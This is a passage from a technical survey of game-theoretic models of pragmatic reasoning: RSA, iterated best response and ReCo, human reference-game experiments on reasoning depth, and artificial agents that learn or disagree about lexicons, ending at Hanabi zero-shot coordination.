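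With equally likely meanings, free utterances and $\alpha = 1$, an RSA speaker rescales the listener's latest table so that her probabilities sum to one for each meaning. Jacob and colleagues point out that ReCo does something similar, except that it uses the average table and gives less weight to options that are improbable under the default. They suggest reading ReCo as a variant of RSA with these two changes. But ReCo also makes a third change by putting the listener's probabilities into an exponential. Its speaker cares about the probability of success, where an RSA speaker cares about its logarithm, and in that respect ReCo is closer to iterated quantal response. In the curry game with a default of even odds, ReCo and iterated quantal response have the same threshold, with babbling the only equilibrium when ReCo's $\lambda$ is 0.25 or more, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 2 or less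 in iterated quantal response.

### What the guarantees cover

Jacob and colleagues list three guarantees in the preprint, of which the published version repeats two. The one it leaves out concerns regret, which compares what a player earned over $T$ rounds with what the best single policy would have earned against the same play by the partner:

$$R_T = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde u(\pi, \text{partner}_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde u(\pi_t, \text{partner}_t)$$

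Under piKL-Hedge, regret grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of $T$, so regret per round goes to zero. The proof by Jacob, Wu and colleagues requires the default to give every option some probability, because the bound contains the largest value of $\log(1/\tau)$. A literal default for the some-all game gives forbidden options zero probability, but it is easy to remove them from each row and apply the theorem to the rest.

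Low regret also guarantees that the players' average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria of the game with penalties. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of policies such that neither player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed policy while the other keeps following the distribution. The players' choices may be correlated, as if a referee drew a pair of policies and told each player their part.

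This is much weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Suppose there were no penalties and a coin toss told Sally and Robin whether to use the ordinary code or the reverse. They would always understand each other, and neither could gain by committing to one code, so this would be a coarse correlated equilibrium. But Sally's average policy would be to use each word half the time whatever she wants, and Robin's would be to ignore what he hears. If they played these averages independently, they would be babbling. Jacob, Wu and colleagues prove that the average policies come close to a Nash equilibrium only in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, which excludes signaling games with shared interests.

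The remaining guarantee limits how far a player's average policy $\bar\pi$ can move from the default:

$$D(\bar\pi \,\|\, \tau) \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{R_T}{T} + D_{\max}\right)$$

Here $D_{\max}$ is the range of the player's possible payoffs. The bound is valid but often uninformative. In a Horn game with a default of even odds, no speaker can be further than 1.39 from the default, even if she always uses a different utterance for each meaning. If the payoff range is about 1.1, the bound is below 1.39 only when $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.8, and at such values the implicature hardly appears.

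None of these results picks out a single outcome or ensures that the players understand each other, although the abstract of the published paper mentions "formal guarantees of communicative success". In the curry game with a default of even odds, ReCo starts with both players babbling and stays there at any $\lambda$. Regret and the distance from the default are both zero, and Sally gets the right curry half the time.

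### Solving the Horn game

ReCo does better in the Horn game, where the default is also even. Jacob and colleagues use priors of 2/3 and 1/3 and costs of 0.1 and 0.2.

At the start, the lower-cost utterance is better by 0.1 for either meaning. An RSA speaker would favour it equally for both, but ReCo multiplies the gain by the meaning's prior, so the speaker's incentive to use that utterance is 0.067 for the common meaning and 0.033 for the rare one. She therefore starts to avoid the higher-cost utterance more for the common meaning.

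The listener's incentive to interpret $u$ as $m$ is $p(m)S(u \mid m)$, the probability that the speaker means $m$ and says $u$. If he seldom hears an utterance, he gains little by interpreting it accurately, so he stays near his default. Suppose the speaker used the lower-cost utterance for everything. The listener would learn to interpret it as the common meaning, but he would still interpret the higher-cost one as either meaning with equal probability. A speaker with the rare meaning would then do better with the higher-cost utterance. Something similar happens in IBR when the listener hears an unexpected utterance, but in ReCo the utterance's probability doesn't have to be exactly zero.

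With the same $\lambda$ for both players, the equilibrium conditions give:

| $\lambda$ | Speaker uses the costly utterance for the common meaning | Speaker uses it for the rare meaning | Listener interprets it as rare | Listener interprets the cheaper one as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 49% | 43% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 71% | 72% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 95% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 0.1, reversed code | 99.7% | 3% | 0.1% | 4% |

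In the efficient code the listener is less certain about the costly utterance than about the cheaper one, because he hears it less often.

The solution depends on ReCo applying the same penalty for changing any row of the table, however often the player uses that row. If the penalty were proportional to how often the row comes up, the probabilities would cancel, the players would follow the rules of iterated quantal response, and the tie would remain. An equal penalty is defensible if the effort lies in learning a new rule, which a player does once, but it makes less sense if the effort lies in each unusual use of a word.

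The reversed code in the last line of the table is also an equilibrium at $\lambda = 0.1$, so two players who already used it would keep it. ReCo reaches the efficient code because piKL-Hedge starts from even odds, and from there the prior and the costs move both players toward that code.

### How well ReCo fits people's answers

Jacob and colleagues tested the models on four small reference games in which Michael Frank had asked people how likely each word was to refer to each object. They computed the correlation between people's average answers and each model's predictions, with the best parameter settings for each model:

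| Model | All four games | Simple | Complex | Twins | Odd man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCo | 95.96% | 96.02% | 98.18% | 97.61% | 94.97% |
| RSA | 95.07% | 96.02% | 94.74% | 97.61% | 94.97% |
| RD-RSA | 94.98% | 96.02% | 94.35% | 98.98% | 94.97% |
| Best response to a literal speaker | 90.04% | 88.16% | 97.83% | 93.43% | 94.97% |
| Literal listener | 73.57% | 70.10% | 83.86% | 97.61% | 94.97% |

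ReCo leads RSA by less than one percentage point overall, and all of that lead comes from the complex game, which uses the lexicon of three faces. ReCo ties with RSA in the other three games, and RD-RSA is ahead of both in the twins game. Jacob and colleagues chose the settings using the same answers they were predicting, and the complex game has only nine combinations of word and face, so a difference of this size is weak evidence for one model over another.

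Even in the complex game, ReCo's result may have little to do with equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues report one set of predictions, with $\lambda_S = 1$ and $\lambda_L = 0.1$. The strong penalty on the speaker keeps her almost literal. She says "glasses" for the middle face 53% of the time, against 50% in the default. The listener moves much further from the default. On hearing "moustache", he gives the face with only a moustache a probability of 0.84, but on hearing "glasses" he gives the middle face only 0.55. This is roughly what a listener would do after one step of reasoning about a literal speaker. The best response to a literal speaker, which takes that one step, scores 97.83% in this game, nearly as high as ReCo.

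The other test used Colors in Context, a collection of 948 games in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three. The default semantics came from two neural networks trained on people's descriptions, one as a speaker and one as a listener. For each description, the candidate utterances were the one the person had used and five that the speaker network generated for each of the three colours, 16 in all. On the test set, the literal listener picked the right colour 83.34% of the time, RSA and RD-RSA 83.41%, ReCo 83.62% and best response 74.28%.

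ReCo's advantage over RSA is about ten descriptions in a test set of about 4,700. The sampling error on each accuracy figure is around half a percentage point, more than twice the difference between the two models. The strongest evidence here is against hard best responses, which discarded much of the information in the literal listener. The results show that ReCo describes people about as well as RSA, which was worth establishing because the two models are built so differently.

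### Has the starting point gone?

IBR and RSA use the lexicon to set the first player's policy, and later players respond only to one another. ReCo uses the lexicon to define reference policies and penalizes both players in every round for departing from them. This penalty keeps the lexicon's influence from eventually disappearing, as it does in RSA when $\alpha$ is below 1 and the lexicon has no zeros.

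In the curry game, whether the starting policies matter depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the default gives each word its usual meaning with probability 0.6, for both Sally and Robin. With $\lambda = 0.2$, there is only one equilibrium, in which they follow the usual meanings 93% of the time. Even if they started with the reversed code, the penalty would bring them back, so their starting policies don't matter. With $\lambda = 0.1$, there are two stable equilibria, one in which they follow the usual meanings 99.5% of the time and one in which they do so only 1% of the time. The starting policies then determine which one they reach. ReCo reaches the ordinary code because it starts at 50%, just above the boundary at 43%.

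So ReCo removes the dependence on the starting point only where the penalty is strong enough or where zeros in the default semantics allow only one code, as in the some-all game. In their tests on Frank's games, Jacob and colleagues ran ReCo with ten random seeds and kept the run with the highest combined objective. This precaution would be unnecessary if every run reached the same result.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, prove a general result of this kind for groups of language models that work together. They add a term for randomness to each agent's objective and show that the group has a single equilibrium if this term outweighs the agents' influence on each other's choices. They note that the condition can be too strict for large language models, and treat it mainly as a guide to design. In a signaling game, communication depends on the players influencing each other, so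 a penalty strong enough to guarantee a single equilibrium may also stop them from reaching a precise code.

A sceptic could reply that the result now depends on the default instead of the starting point. If the default gave each word its usual meaning with probability 0.4, the same calculation at $\lambda = 0.2$ would yield the reversed code. A modeller must still choose the default, decide whether the listener's default includes the prior, and set two values of $\lambda$. These values don't carry over between games, because the players multiply every gain by the probability of a meaning. For the same $\lambda$, the penalty is five times as large relative to the gains with ten equally likely meanings as with two.

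The sceptic is right about the lexicon, but any model needs one, since the payoffs of a signaling game don't depend on what words mean. ReCo removes the choice of whether the speaker or the listener goes first and, except at very small values of $\lambda$, the choice of depth. The modeller must instead choose the strength of the penalty. That seems a reasonable trade, because the modeller can estimate $\lambda$ from data and the predictions change smoothly as it varies, except where an equilibrium appears or vanishes.

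The same problem came up when researchers applied the method to language models. In *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a generator tries to convey to a discriminator whether an answer is meant to be correct, with the language model's own probabilities as the default. On several benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model using this method outperformed a 65-billion-parameter model without it. *Truth or Deceit?* (2024) objects that such a game has several equilibria, some of them poor, and adds a rule that the generator must respond differently to "correct" and "incorrect", which excludes babbling by assumption. *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) builds on that version to answer questions about medical images.

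Another way to get a single outcome is to put literal meaning into the payoffs. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) uses a test game with four states in which the speaker earns a reward for sending the signal that matches the true state. This reward is more than twice as large as any other gain or loss in her payoff. Honest signals are therefore best for her whatever the listener does, and the game has exactly one equilibrium. However, this leaves the speaker no reason to use pragmatics, since she never gains by departing from the literal code.

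## How many steps people take, and from where

IBR and RSA assume that people start from literal meaning and take some number of steps away from it. Psychologists have tested both assumptions with reference games, which are signaling games about a few objects that both players can see. In the game with three faces (moustache only, glasses and moustache, hat and glasses), a literal listener who hears "moustache" or "glasses" has to guess between two faces.

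A depth-1 listener, who responds to a literal speaker, can do better with "moustache". A speaker who means the face with only a moustache has no other word, while one who means the middle face says "glasses" half the time. The same reasoning doesn't help with "glasses", because a speaker has one other word for each of the two faces with glasses. Only a depth-2 listener can solve that case, because he expects a speaker who meant the last face to say "hat". Researchers call the "moustache" case the simple inference and the "glasses" case the complex inference.

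### Performance falls as the steps increase

Degen and Franke (2012), in *Optimal Reasoning About Referential Expressions*, tested both inferences with pictures of monsters and robots in hats and scarves. Speakers could send one of four messages, two for kinds of monster and two for colours of hat. Degen and Franke recruited 30 people as listeners and 30 as speakers, and gave each person 36 trials, including six simple and six complex ones. On trials where nothing favoured either of two options, people chose at chance. On the others, they chose the option that IBR predicts this often:

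| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 79% | 54% |
| Speakers | 95% | 50% |

Degen and Franke take the drop as evidence for stepwise models over equilibrium models, since players in a perfect equilibrium would solve both kinds of trial. The argument is less strong against ReCo, because its penalty for departing from the default semantics also weakens the complex inference.

IBR predicts the same choices for speakers and listeners at each depth, so it doesn't explain why speakers did better on the simple trials. Degen and Franke suggest that people want to be sure of success. In the simple case, a depth-1 speaker is already certain that the listener will understand, but a depth-1 listener is only 2/3 confident in his choice. In the complex case, the listener becomes certain at depth 2 and the speaker only at depth 3. This would also explain why listeners did slightly better on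 the complex trials, though a difference of four percentage points between groups of 30 is weak evidence.

Vogel, Gomez Emilsson and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Reason Pragmatically with Cognitive Limitations*, collected the answers for the three-face game. They asked each of 180 people about a single word, using faces or similar pictures of boats, pizzas and snowmen. With "hat", which needs no inference, 95% chose correctly. In an easier game with another 120 people, 95% were right when the word fitted one object and 75% when they needed the simple inference. The table compares people's answers to the two harder words with the beliefs of several model listeners:

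| Listener | "moustache" means the face with only a moustache | "glasses" means the middle face |
|---|---|---|
| literal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| depth 1, responding to a literal speaker | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| RSA at depth 2, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| RSA at depth 2, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| RSA at depth 4, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| people | 77% | 52% |

People come closest to the depth-1 listener. IBR at depth 2 would get every answer right.

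### Why depth and rationality are hard to separate

Zaslavsky and colleagues used Vogel's data, started from the literal listener, and found that the fit to people's answers improves for a few rounds and then gets worse. RSA fits best at $\alpha = 0.9$ after one full round, with a correlation of 0.98, and RD-RSA at $\alpha = 1.2$ after five rounds, with a correlation of 0.97. The decline makes sense because further rounds keep strengthening the complex inference, which people rarely draw.

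One model therefore needs one round and the other five to describe the same answers almost equally well. RD-RSA stops immediately at $\alpha = 1$, so at 1.2 each round changes the policies only a little. We can infer very little about how many steps people take from the number of rounds in the best-fitting model.

In RSA, doubling $\alpha$ has almost the same effect on "glasses" as adding a round. The two predictions for "moustache" differ by seven percentage points, but Vogel and colleagues asked only 60 people about that word, so the sampling error is about five points.

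At low depths, taking fewer steps and having a low $\alpha$ explain the same behavior. A literal speaker is the same as an RSA speaker with $\alpha = 0$, so a depth-1 listener is also a depth-2 listener who thinks the speaker doesn't care about being understood. If a fitted $\alpha$ is low, people may be choosing carelessly, or some of them may be taking fewer steps than the model assumes. In long chains, adding steps doesn't make up for a low $\alpha$, but an experiment that reaches only the first round or two can't show this.

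### Averages and individuals

A person's reasoning depth is easier to infer from their answers across easy and hard problems than from a single answer. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) gave 60 listeners and 60 speakers 66 trials each, including 12 simple and 12 complex ones. After removing the people who made the most errors, they analysed 51 listeners and 50 speakers. Listeners chose the predicted object on 77% of simple trials and 57% of complex ones, compared with 46% on trials where they could only guess. Speakers scored 82% on simple trials and 53% on complex ones, compared with 48% when guessing.

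An RSA model in which every speaker is at depth 1 and every listener at depth 2 matched these averages with a correlation of 0.997. But few of the listeners behaved like the average. Some guessed on both kinds of trial, many solved only the simple ones, and a few solved both. Franke and Degen therefore fitted a model in which people can differ in depth:

| | Literal | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
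| Listeners | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Speakers | 12% | 84% | 4% |

A more flexible model always fits at least as well as a simpler one, so the comparison penalized flexibility. The listeners' data favoured the mixture by more than 30 billion to one over a model in which 95% of listeners are at depth 2. The speakers' data slightly favoured the simpler model, in which 95% of speakers are at depth 1.

The fitted values of $\alpha$ also changed, rising for listeners from 1.6 when the model put everyone at depth 2 to 5.9 when it allowed for shallower reasoners. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because in the mixture model $\alpha$ also controls how consistently depth-1 listeners choose. Still, one would expect such a gap if the simpler model accounted for shallow reasoning with a lower $\alpha$, as if it were careless choice.

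The proportions don't carry over well to other versions of the task. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, warned that people can score well in this game for the wrong reasons. The monster pictures had biases, so Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, used coloured shapes in a larger study of 254 people. People chose the predicted object on 72.1% of simple trials and 62.1% of complex ones. About 34% looked like literal listeners, 26% like depth-1 listeners and 40% like depth-2 listeners. People who scored higher on tests of logical reasoning and of understanding other people's mental states drew more of the inferences. Working memory made no detectable difference.

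### The literal-listener challenge

The best-known evidence for RSA comes from Frank and Goodman's *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). They showed people three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. Speakers bet on which word they would use for one of the objects, and listeners bet on which object a word such as "blue" referred to. A third group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word, and these bets provided a measured prior. The paper's supplementary materials list 206 people in the speaker group, 263 in the listener group and 276 in the third group.

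With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with speakers' bets and 0.99 with listeners' bets. The correlation for listeners fell to 0.87 without the predictions of 0 and 100, which any model that includes the words' literal meanings would get right. Frank and Goodman did not report how well a literal listener with the same prior would have done.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, added that baseline. They point out that listeners could gain from pragmatic reasoning on only about a quarter of the original items. In their first experiment, with 3,374 people across the three tasks, the literal listener's predictions correlated with listeners' choices at 0.89 and RSA's at 0.87. Without the trivial predictions, the correlations fell to 0.61 and 0.52.

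The prior accounts for much of this. Suppose the objects are two blue boots and a blue mitt, and the speaker says "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so RSA shifts some belief towards the boots. But the mitt stands out, and 69% of people chose it when they didn't understand the word, so the literal listener gives it a probability of 0.69. RSA lowers this to 0.58, but 79% of the people who heard "blue" chose the mitt.

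A fairer test of the inference has a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, where no object stands out much. On hearing "blue" or "boot", RSA with equal priors gives the blue boot a probability of 0.60, because the speaker has a better word for either of the others. In three experiments by Sikos and colleagues, people chose the blue boot, or its equivalent with other shapes and colours, this often:

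| Experiment | After a colour word | After a shape word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 46% |
| 2, with 1,440 people | 64% | 45% |
| 3, with 811 people and a story about defusing a bomb | 61% | 37% |

RSA's predictions are good for colour words in the last two experiments but poor for shape words in all three. The prior can't explain this difference, since it is the same for both kinds of word. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun, and that an adjective on its own makes them stop and think. The bomb story made the task more engaging but did not make listeners more pragmatic overall.

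Speakers did much better. In the first experiment, 94% of those who had to identify the blue mitt said "mitt", and 90% of those who had to identify the green boot said "green". A listener who knew how these speakers behaved, and thought the objects equally likely, would have given the blue boot a probability of 0.84 on hearing "blue" and 0.87 on hearing "boot". Actual listeners inferred much less from the words than the speakers' behavior justified.

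However, the experiments count only against depth-2 reasoning. They can't test for depth 1, because every object in these games has exactly two true words. A literal speaker uses each word half the time, so a depth-1 listener interprets words the same way a literal listener does. The results are also compatible with an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Sikos and colleagues acknowledge that their measured prior may include some reasoning about speakers, because people gave it while trying to guess what a speaker meant.

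Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, reply that a single trial shows what people try first, which may be less than they can do. They point to longer games, where listeners score above chance on complex trials and in some studies improve with practice. In their computer model of the task, a listener can use one of three strategies:

1. Accept any object that fits the message.
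2. Accept an object only if no other message fits it.
3. Accept an object only if no other message would identify it unambiguously.

These correspond roughly to depths 0, 1 and 2. If a strategy doesn't leave exactly one object, the model may try another, and it gradually learns which strategies are worth the effort. Duff and colleagues then tested people and found that those who kept looking longer for a solution drew more of the inferences, as the model predicts, although some of its numerical predictions were wrong.

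This is a good reply to the claim that people lack the ability. But the main point about behaviour still holds: most listeners don't start at depth 2 when the game is new to them.

### When the speaker really is literal

Listeners also adjust to who they think is speaking. In a study by Mayn, Loy and Demberg, people were more likely to take an ambiguous message literally when they believed it came from a child, and to draw the implicature when they believed it came from an adult. A natural model is a listener who is unsure whether the speaker is literal or pragmatic and averages over both. But this model favours the implicature even when the listener is certain that the speaker is literal, because the listener can still reason from how many messages the speaker had to choose from.

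Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction directly in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*. They told people that a simple program would pick at random among the true messages. On the important trials, the message "green" fitted a green square and a green triangle. The program had no message for "square", so "green" was twice as likely to come from the square as from the triangle. People divided 100 points among the objects, and a depth-1 listener would give the square about 67.

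Of the 79 people in the analysis, only one gave answers close to that in the first half. Most gave the two objects 50 points each. Mayn and colleagues then had some participants list every message true of each object before answering. Their lists were 95% accurate, but most still answered 50.

This is the mistake that Franke compared with the puzzle of the three cards. If people make it, Franke's two starting points lead to the same behaviour. (An answer of 50 would be correct if people thought the program was twice as likely to refer to the triangle, since it has twice as many messages. Mayn and colleagues doubt that many people held such a complicated prior.)

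The result also casts doubt on what "depth 1" means for the more than half of Franke and Degen's listeners who chose as a depth-1 listener would. They may have been thinking about a cooperative speaker but noticing better messages only in the easy cases. Some of Mayn and colleagues' participants explained the program's choice by what it would have been sensible to say, despite the instructions.

### What the limits can predict

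If most people stop within two steps, the lexicon and prior directly affect what they do, even where the limit doesn't depend on them. In the some-all game at $\alpha = 1$, for example, a depth-2 listener who hears "some" gives "some but not all" a probability of 0.75 under the usual lexicon, but 0.84 if "some" applies to the meaning "all" only to degree 0.3. The limit is the same for both lexicons.

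The limit is more useful for predicting which way reasoning moves people. In the some-all game, each step strengthens the implicature, so people who reason further should draw it more firmly. But the limit can give the wrong direction for the first step. If people occasionally exaggerate with "all" and $\alpha$ is low, the implicature starts to fade only after the first round, so it would not fade for people who stop early.

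Results that need many steps are harder to connect with behaviour. Few people get past depth 2 in reference games, so the participants who coordinated on Bergen and colleagues' three-way Horn pairing probably used a shortcut instead of a long chain of reasoning.

Long chains could still matter if the steps take place during learning. Vogel and colleagues trained a neural network as a listener on a literal speaker's choices, then trained a speaker network on that listener's interpretations, and kept alternating. The trained listener answers directly, without recursion. It was right about 70% of the time on the complex inference, better than people's 52% but well short of IBR. If people learn similarly, the habits they bring to a conversation already reflect earlier steps, and one more step could take them far from the lexicon.

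## Artificial agents that learn their starting point or do not share it

In the small games discussed so far, the modeller writes the lexicon and gives it to both players. Nobody could write one for photographs or for all of English, so researchers who build artificial agents train a model on examples and use it as the literal speaker or listener. Jacob and colleagues did this when they applied ReCo to descriptions of colours. The starting point then includes any errors the model learned. The agents can't consider every possible utterance, so they reason about a sample. Two agents may also start from different lexicons, or reason to different depths, without knowing it.

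### A language model as the literal listener

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses language models as literal listeners in the party game Wavelength. The speaker sees a number on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and the listener guesses the number. For example, the clue for 75 on a scale from "hot" (0) to "cold" (100) might be "early winter". The researchers collected clues and guesses from 708 people for 100 such problems. They then used a language model's guesses as the literal listener's, had the same model supply one alternative clue for each possible number, and ran one round of RSA with $\alpha = 1$.

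Clues chosen with RSA were significantly better than those the model gave when it answered directly or reasoned step by step first. RSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of guesses, which was already close to human accuracy for the largest models. In one failure, the RSA listener became less confident in a correct extreme guess because the alternative clues also pointed to extreme numbers.

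The some-all game shows how much the sample of alternatives matters. Suppose the lexicon is perfect, the meanings are equally likely, the utterances are free and $\alpha$ is 1. A depth-2 listener who hears "some" then has these beliefs:

| Utterances in the sample | Belief in "some but not all" |
|---|---|
| "some" | 0.50 |
| "some", "all" | 0.75 |
| "some", "all", "some but not all" | 0.50 |

It is also difficult to call a language model literal, because the people who wrote its training data already used "some" to convey "not all". *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) contrasts RSA, which keeps literal and pragmatic meaning apart, with language models that learn pragmatic behaviour directly from data. If a model's supposedly literal reading of "some" already gives "some but not all" a probability of 0.75, one round of RSA raises it to 0.83, which a truly literal listener would reach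 only after two rounds.

### How a small disagreement grows

Suppose Sally and Robin are artificial agents that learned the two curry words from poor data. Sally's lexicon gives each word its usual meaning with probability 0.55, and Robin's with probability 0.45. Each agent assumes that the other has the same lexicon. The tastes are equally likely, the words are free and $\alpha$ is 2, so by the cross-ratio law each full round doubles the logarithm of each agent's odds:

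| Depths of Sally and Robin | Sally uses the usual word | Robin's belief in the usual meaning | Success together | Success with a partner who shares the lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Robin guesses in proportion to his beliefs. An engineer who tested each agent only with copies of itself would conclude that more reasoning helps, even though the extra reasoning was making the two agents unable to understand each other.

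If Robin had started at 0.51, both agents would have reached the ordinary code, and reasoning would have removed their disagreement. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, reasoning would have erased both lexicons and left the agents guessing. So the danger arises only when $\alpha$ is above 1 and the two lexicons lie on opposite sides of even odds. For common words, any two agents that learned English should be on the same side. The risk is greater for expressions that the training data leave near even odds and for signals with no prior meaning.

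### Speakers and listeners of different depths

Agents can also share a lexicon but differ in reasoning depth. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) studies this with pictures of coloured shapes. The speaker knows the true lexicon, follows the RSA rule exactly with $\alpha = 1$, and can name the target's colour, its shape or both, with a penalty for each word. A depth-3 speaker models a listener that reasons, so it uses fewer words than a depth-1 speaker, averaging 1.09 compared with 1.24 when there are five pictures.

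The listener has to learn the lexicon. One neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for the message, and the similarity of the two lists measures how well the message fits the picture. In the first experiment, Naszádi and colleagues trained a literal listener and then tested it at two depths without changing what it had learned:

| | Depth-1 speaker | Depth-3 speaker |
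|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Depth-2 listener | 85.6% | 81.2% |

They had expected matching depths to help, but matching recovered only 0.7 of the five percentage points the listener lost through the terse speaker's brevity. The listener's lexicon was imperfect, so a second word helped it more than a second step of reasoning.

In the other experiment, the listener reasoned while it was learning. A depth-2 listener adjusted its networks to make the right picture more probable at the end of the chain of reasoning, instead of at the first step. The test speaker was always at depth 1. After learning from a depth-1 speaker, depth-2 listeners scored 84.8% and literal listeners 80.7%. After learning from a depth-3 speaker, depth-2 listeners scored 83.2% and literal listeners 79.1%. Most of the four-point advantage probably comes from learning a better lexicon, because adding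 depth only at the test had gained almost nothing with a depth-1 speaker.

### Lexicons that change with depth

Training through the recursion also changes what words come to mean. Carlsson and Dubhashi (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Structured Signaling Games*, showed this in a game where some mistakes are worse than others. If the speaker means light blue, a listener who picks dark blue has come closer than one who picks green. Their model gives each pair of meanings a similarity $Z(m,m')$ between 0 and 1 and changes the speaker's rule to:

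$$S_t(u \mid m) \propto \left(\sum_{m'} Z(m,m')\, L_{t-1}(m' \mid u)\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose one word leaves the listener undecided between light and dark blue, and another between light blue and green. An ordinary RSA speaker who means light blue has no preference between the two words. If light blue has a similarity of 0.8 to dark blue and 0.1 to green, the expected similarity between the listener's guess and light blue is 0.9 for the first word and 0.55 for the second. With $\alpha$ at 5, the value Carlsson and Dubhashi used, the new speaker chooses the first word 92% of the time.

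One study began with colour names from 110 languages, using people's naming choices as the literal speaker. It compared agents with a theoretical frontier, the greatest accuracy possible for a vocabulary of a given complexity. After one round, agents that took similarity into account were very close to the frontier. Ordinary RSA agents were no closer than before, and in the limit they seemed to move away from it.

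Carlsson and Dubhashi then let pairs of neural networks learn their own lexicons by trial and error, with a reward whenever the listener picked the right colour. As reasoning depth increased, the similarity-sensitive agents communicated more accurately, but their lexicons became more ambiguous. Ordinary RSA agents also learned more ambiguous lexicons, and their accuracy fell after a few rounds. The reward depends only on the policies at the end of the reasoning, so training doesn't favour precise words if later steps can resolve the ambiguity. A partner who used such a lexicon but reasoned less would probably communicate worse.

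### Learning from someone who adapts to you

An agent that knows it might have the wrong lexicon could try to learn the right one from its partner. Smith, Goodman and Frank (2013), in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, found a paradox here. Suppose Robin isn't sure what the words mean, so he interprets them by averaging over the possible lexicons. Sally knows the right lexicon, but she wants Robin to understand her, so she chooses her words to suit his average. He can't learn the right lexicon from her because it has no effect on what she says. If Sally is also unsure what Robin believes, she needs a probability distribution over his probability distributions, and a player reasoning about her needs one over hers.

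Smith and colleagues avoid the paradox by giving each agent a false belief. The agent assumes that there is one correct lexicon, that everyone else knows it and that everyone expects the agent to know it too. They call this "a kind of 'social anxiety'". With $\ell$ for a possible lexicon, the listener's rules are:

$$P(\ell \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\ell) \prod_i S_1(u_i \mid m_i, \ell)$$
$$L(m \mid u) = \sum_\ell P(\ell \mid \text{data})\, L_2(m \mid u, \ell)$$

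Under the first rule, agents treat each past utterance as the choice of a speaker who knew the lexicon. This lets them learn, and it can also create a convention where none existed. Suppose the agents consider only the ordinary lexicon and its reversal, that in each lexicon a word applies to its taste to degree 0.9, and that $\alpha$ is 1. Sally wants mild curry but doesn't know which lexicon is right, so she tosses a coin and says "mild". Robin guesses, and then finds out what she wanted. He now believes in the ordinary lexicon with probability 0.9. If he guessed correctly, Sally does too, because she treats his guess as that of a listener who knows the lexicon.

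If he guessed wrongly, she assigns probability 0.9 to the reversed lexicon, and they hold opposite views. On the next turn she will probably use the reversed code, and he will probably misunderstand her. That failure returns both of them to even odds and gives them another chance to agree. Two agents who only reason, as in the earlier table, never get this correction. In simulations with many possible lexicons, Smith and colleagues found that pairs who formed contradictory lexicons early usually recovered.

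In the Horn game, uncertainty about the lexicon gives the efficient code a slight advantage. After 30 turns, nearly 70% of simulated pairs had come to treat that code as the literal meaning of the words, and fewer than 20% had adopted the reverse. The agents mistake a bias caused by their partner's uncertainty for knowledge of the language. They don't make this mistake with "some". A learner who hears it used only for "some but not all" still gives substantial probability to the broader literal meaning, since a pragmatic speaker would use the word that way under either lexicon.

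*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also spreads communication over several turns. In its Cooperative RSA game, the speaker reveals one feature of a target object per turn and the listener replies with the objects still in play. They win when only the target is left and lose if the listener ever excludes it, so the listener has a reason to be careful about what depth to assume for the speaker. In the game with three faces, a literal speaker who means the face with a hat and glasses says "glasses" half the time. A listener who assumed a very rational depth-1 speaker would then exclude that face and lose, while one who kept both faces with glasses could wait for the next word.

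*PleaSQLarify* (2026) applies a similar idea to database queries in ordinary language, clarifying ambiguous requests step by step. Such clarification matters most when participants know different things. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) reports that language models still struggle to cooperate in that situation.

### Choosing level 0 in Hanabi

Machine learning researchers study the same selection problem under the name zero-shot coordination. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) define its aim in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* as finding training methods whose agents can cooperate with independently trained agents they have not encountered before. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Agents that train only with copies of themselves tend to do badly on this test because the agents in each run settle on their own arbitrary code.

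The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A player can use a shared token to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The team tries to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25, and scores nothing after three mistakes. A hint has a literal meaning, such as "this card is green", and players can agree that it also means "play this card".

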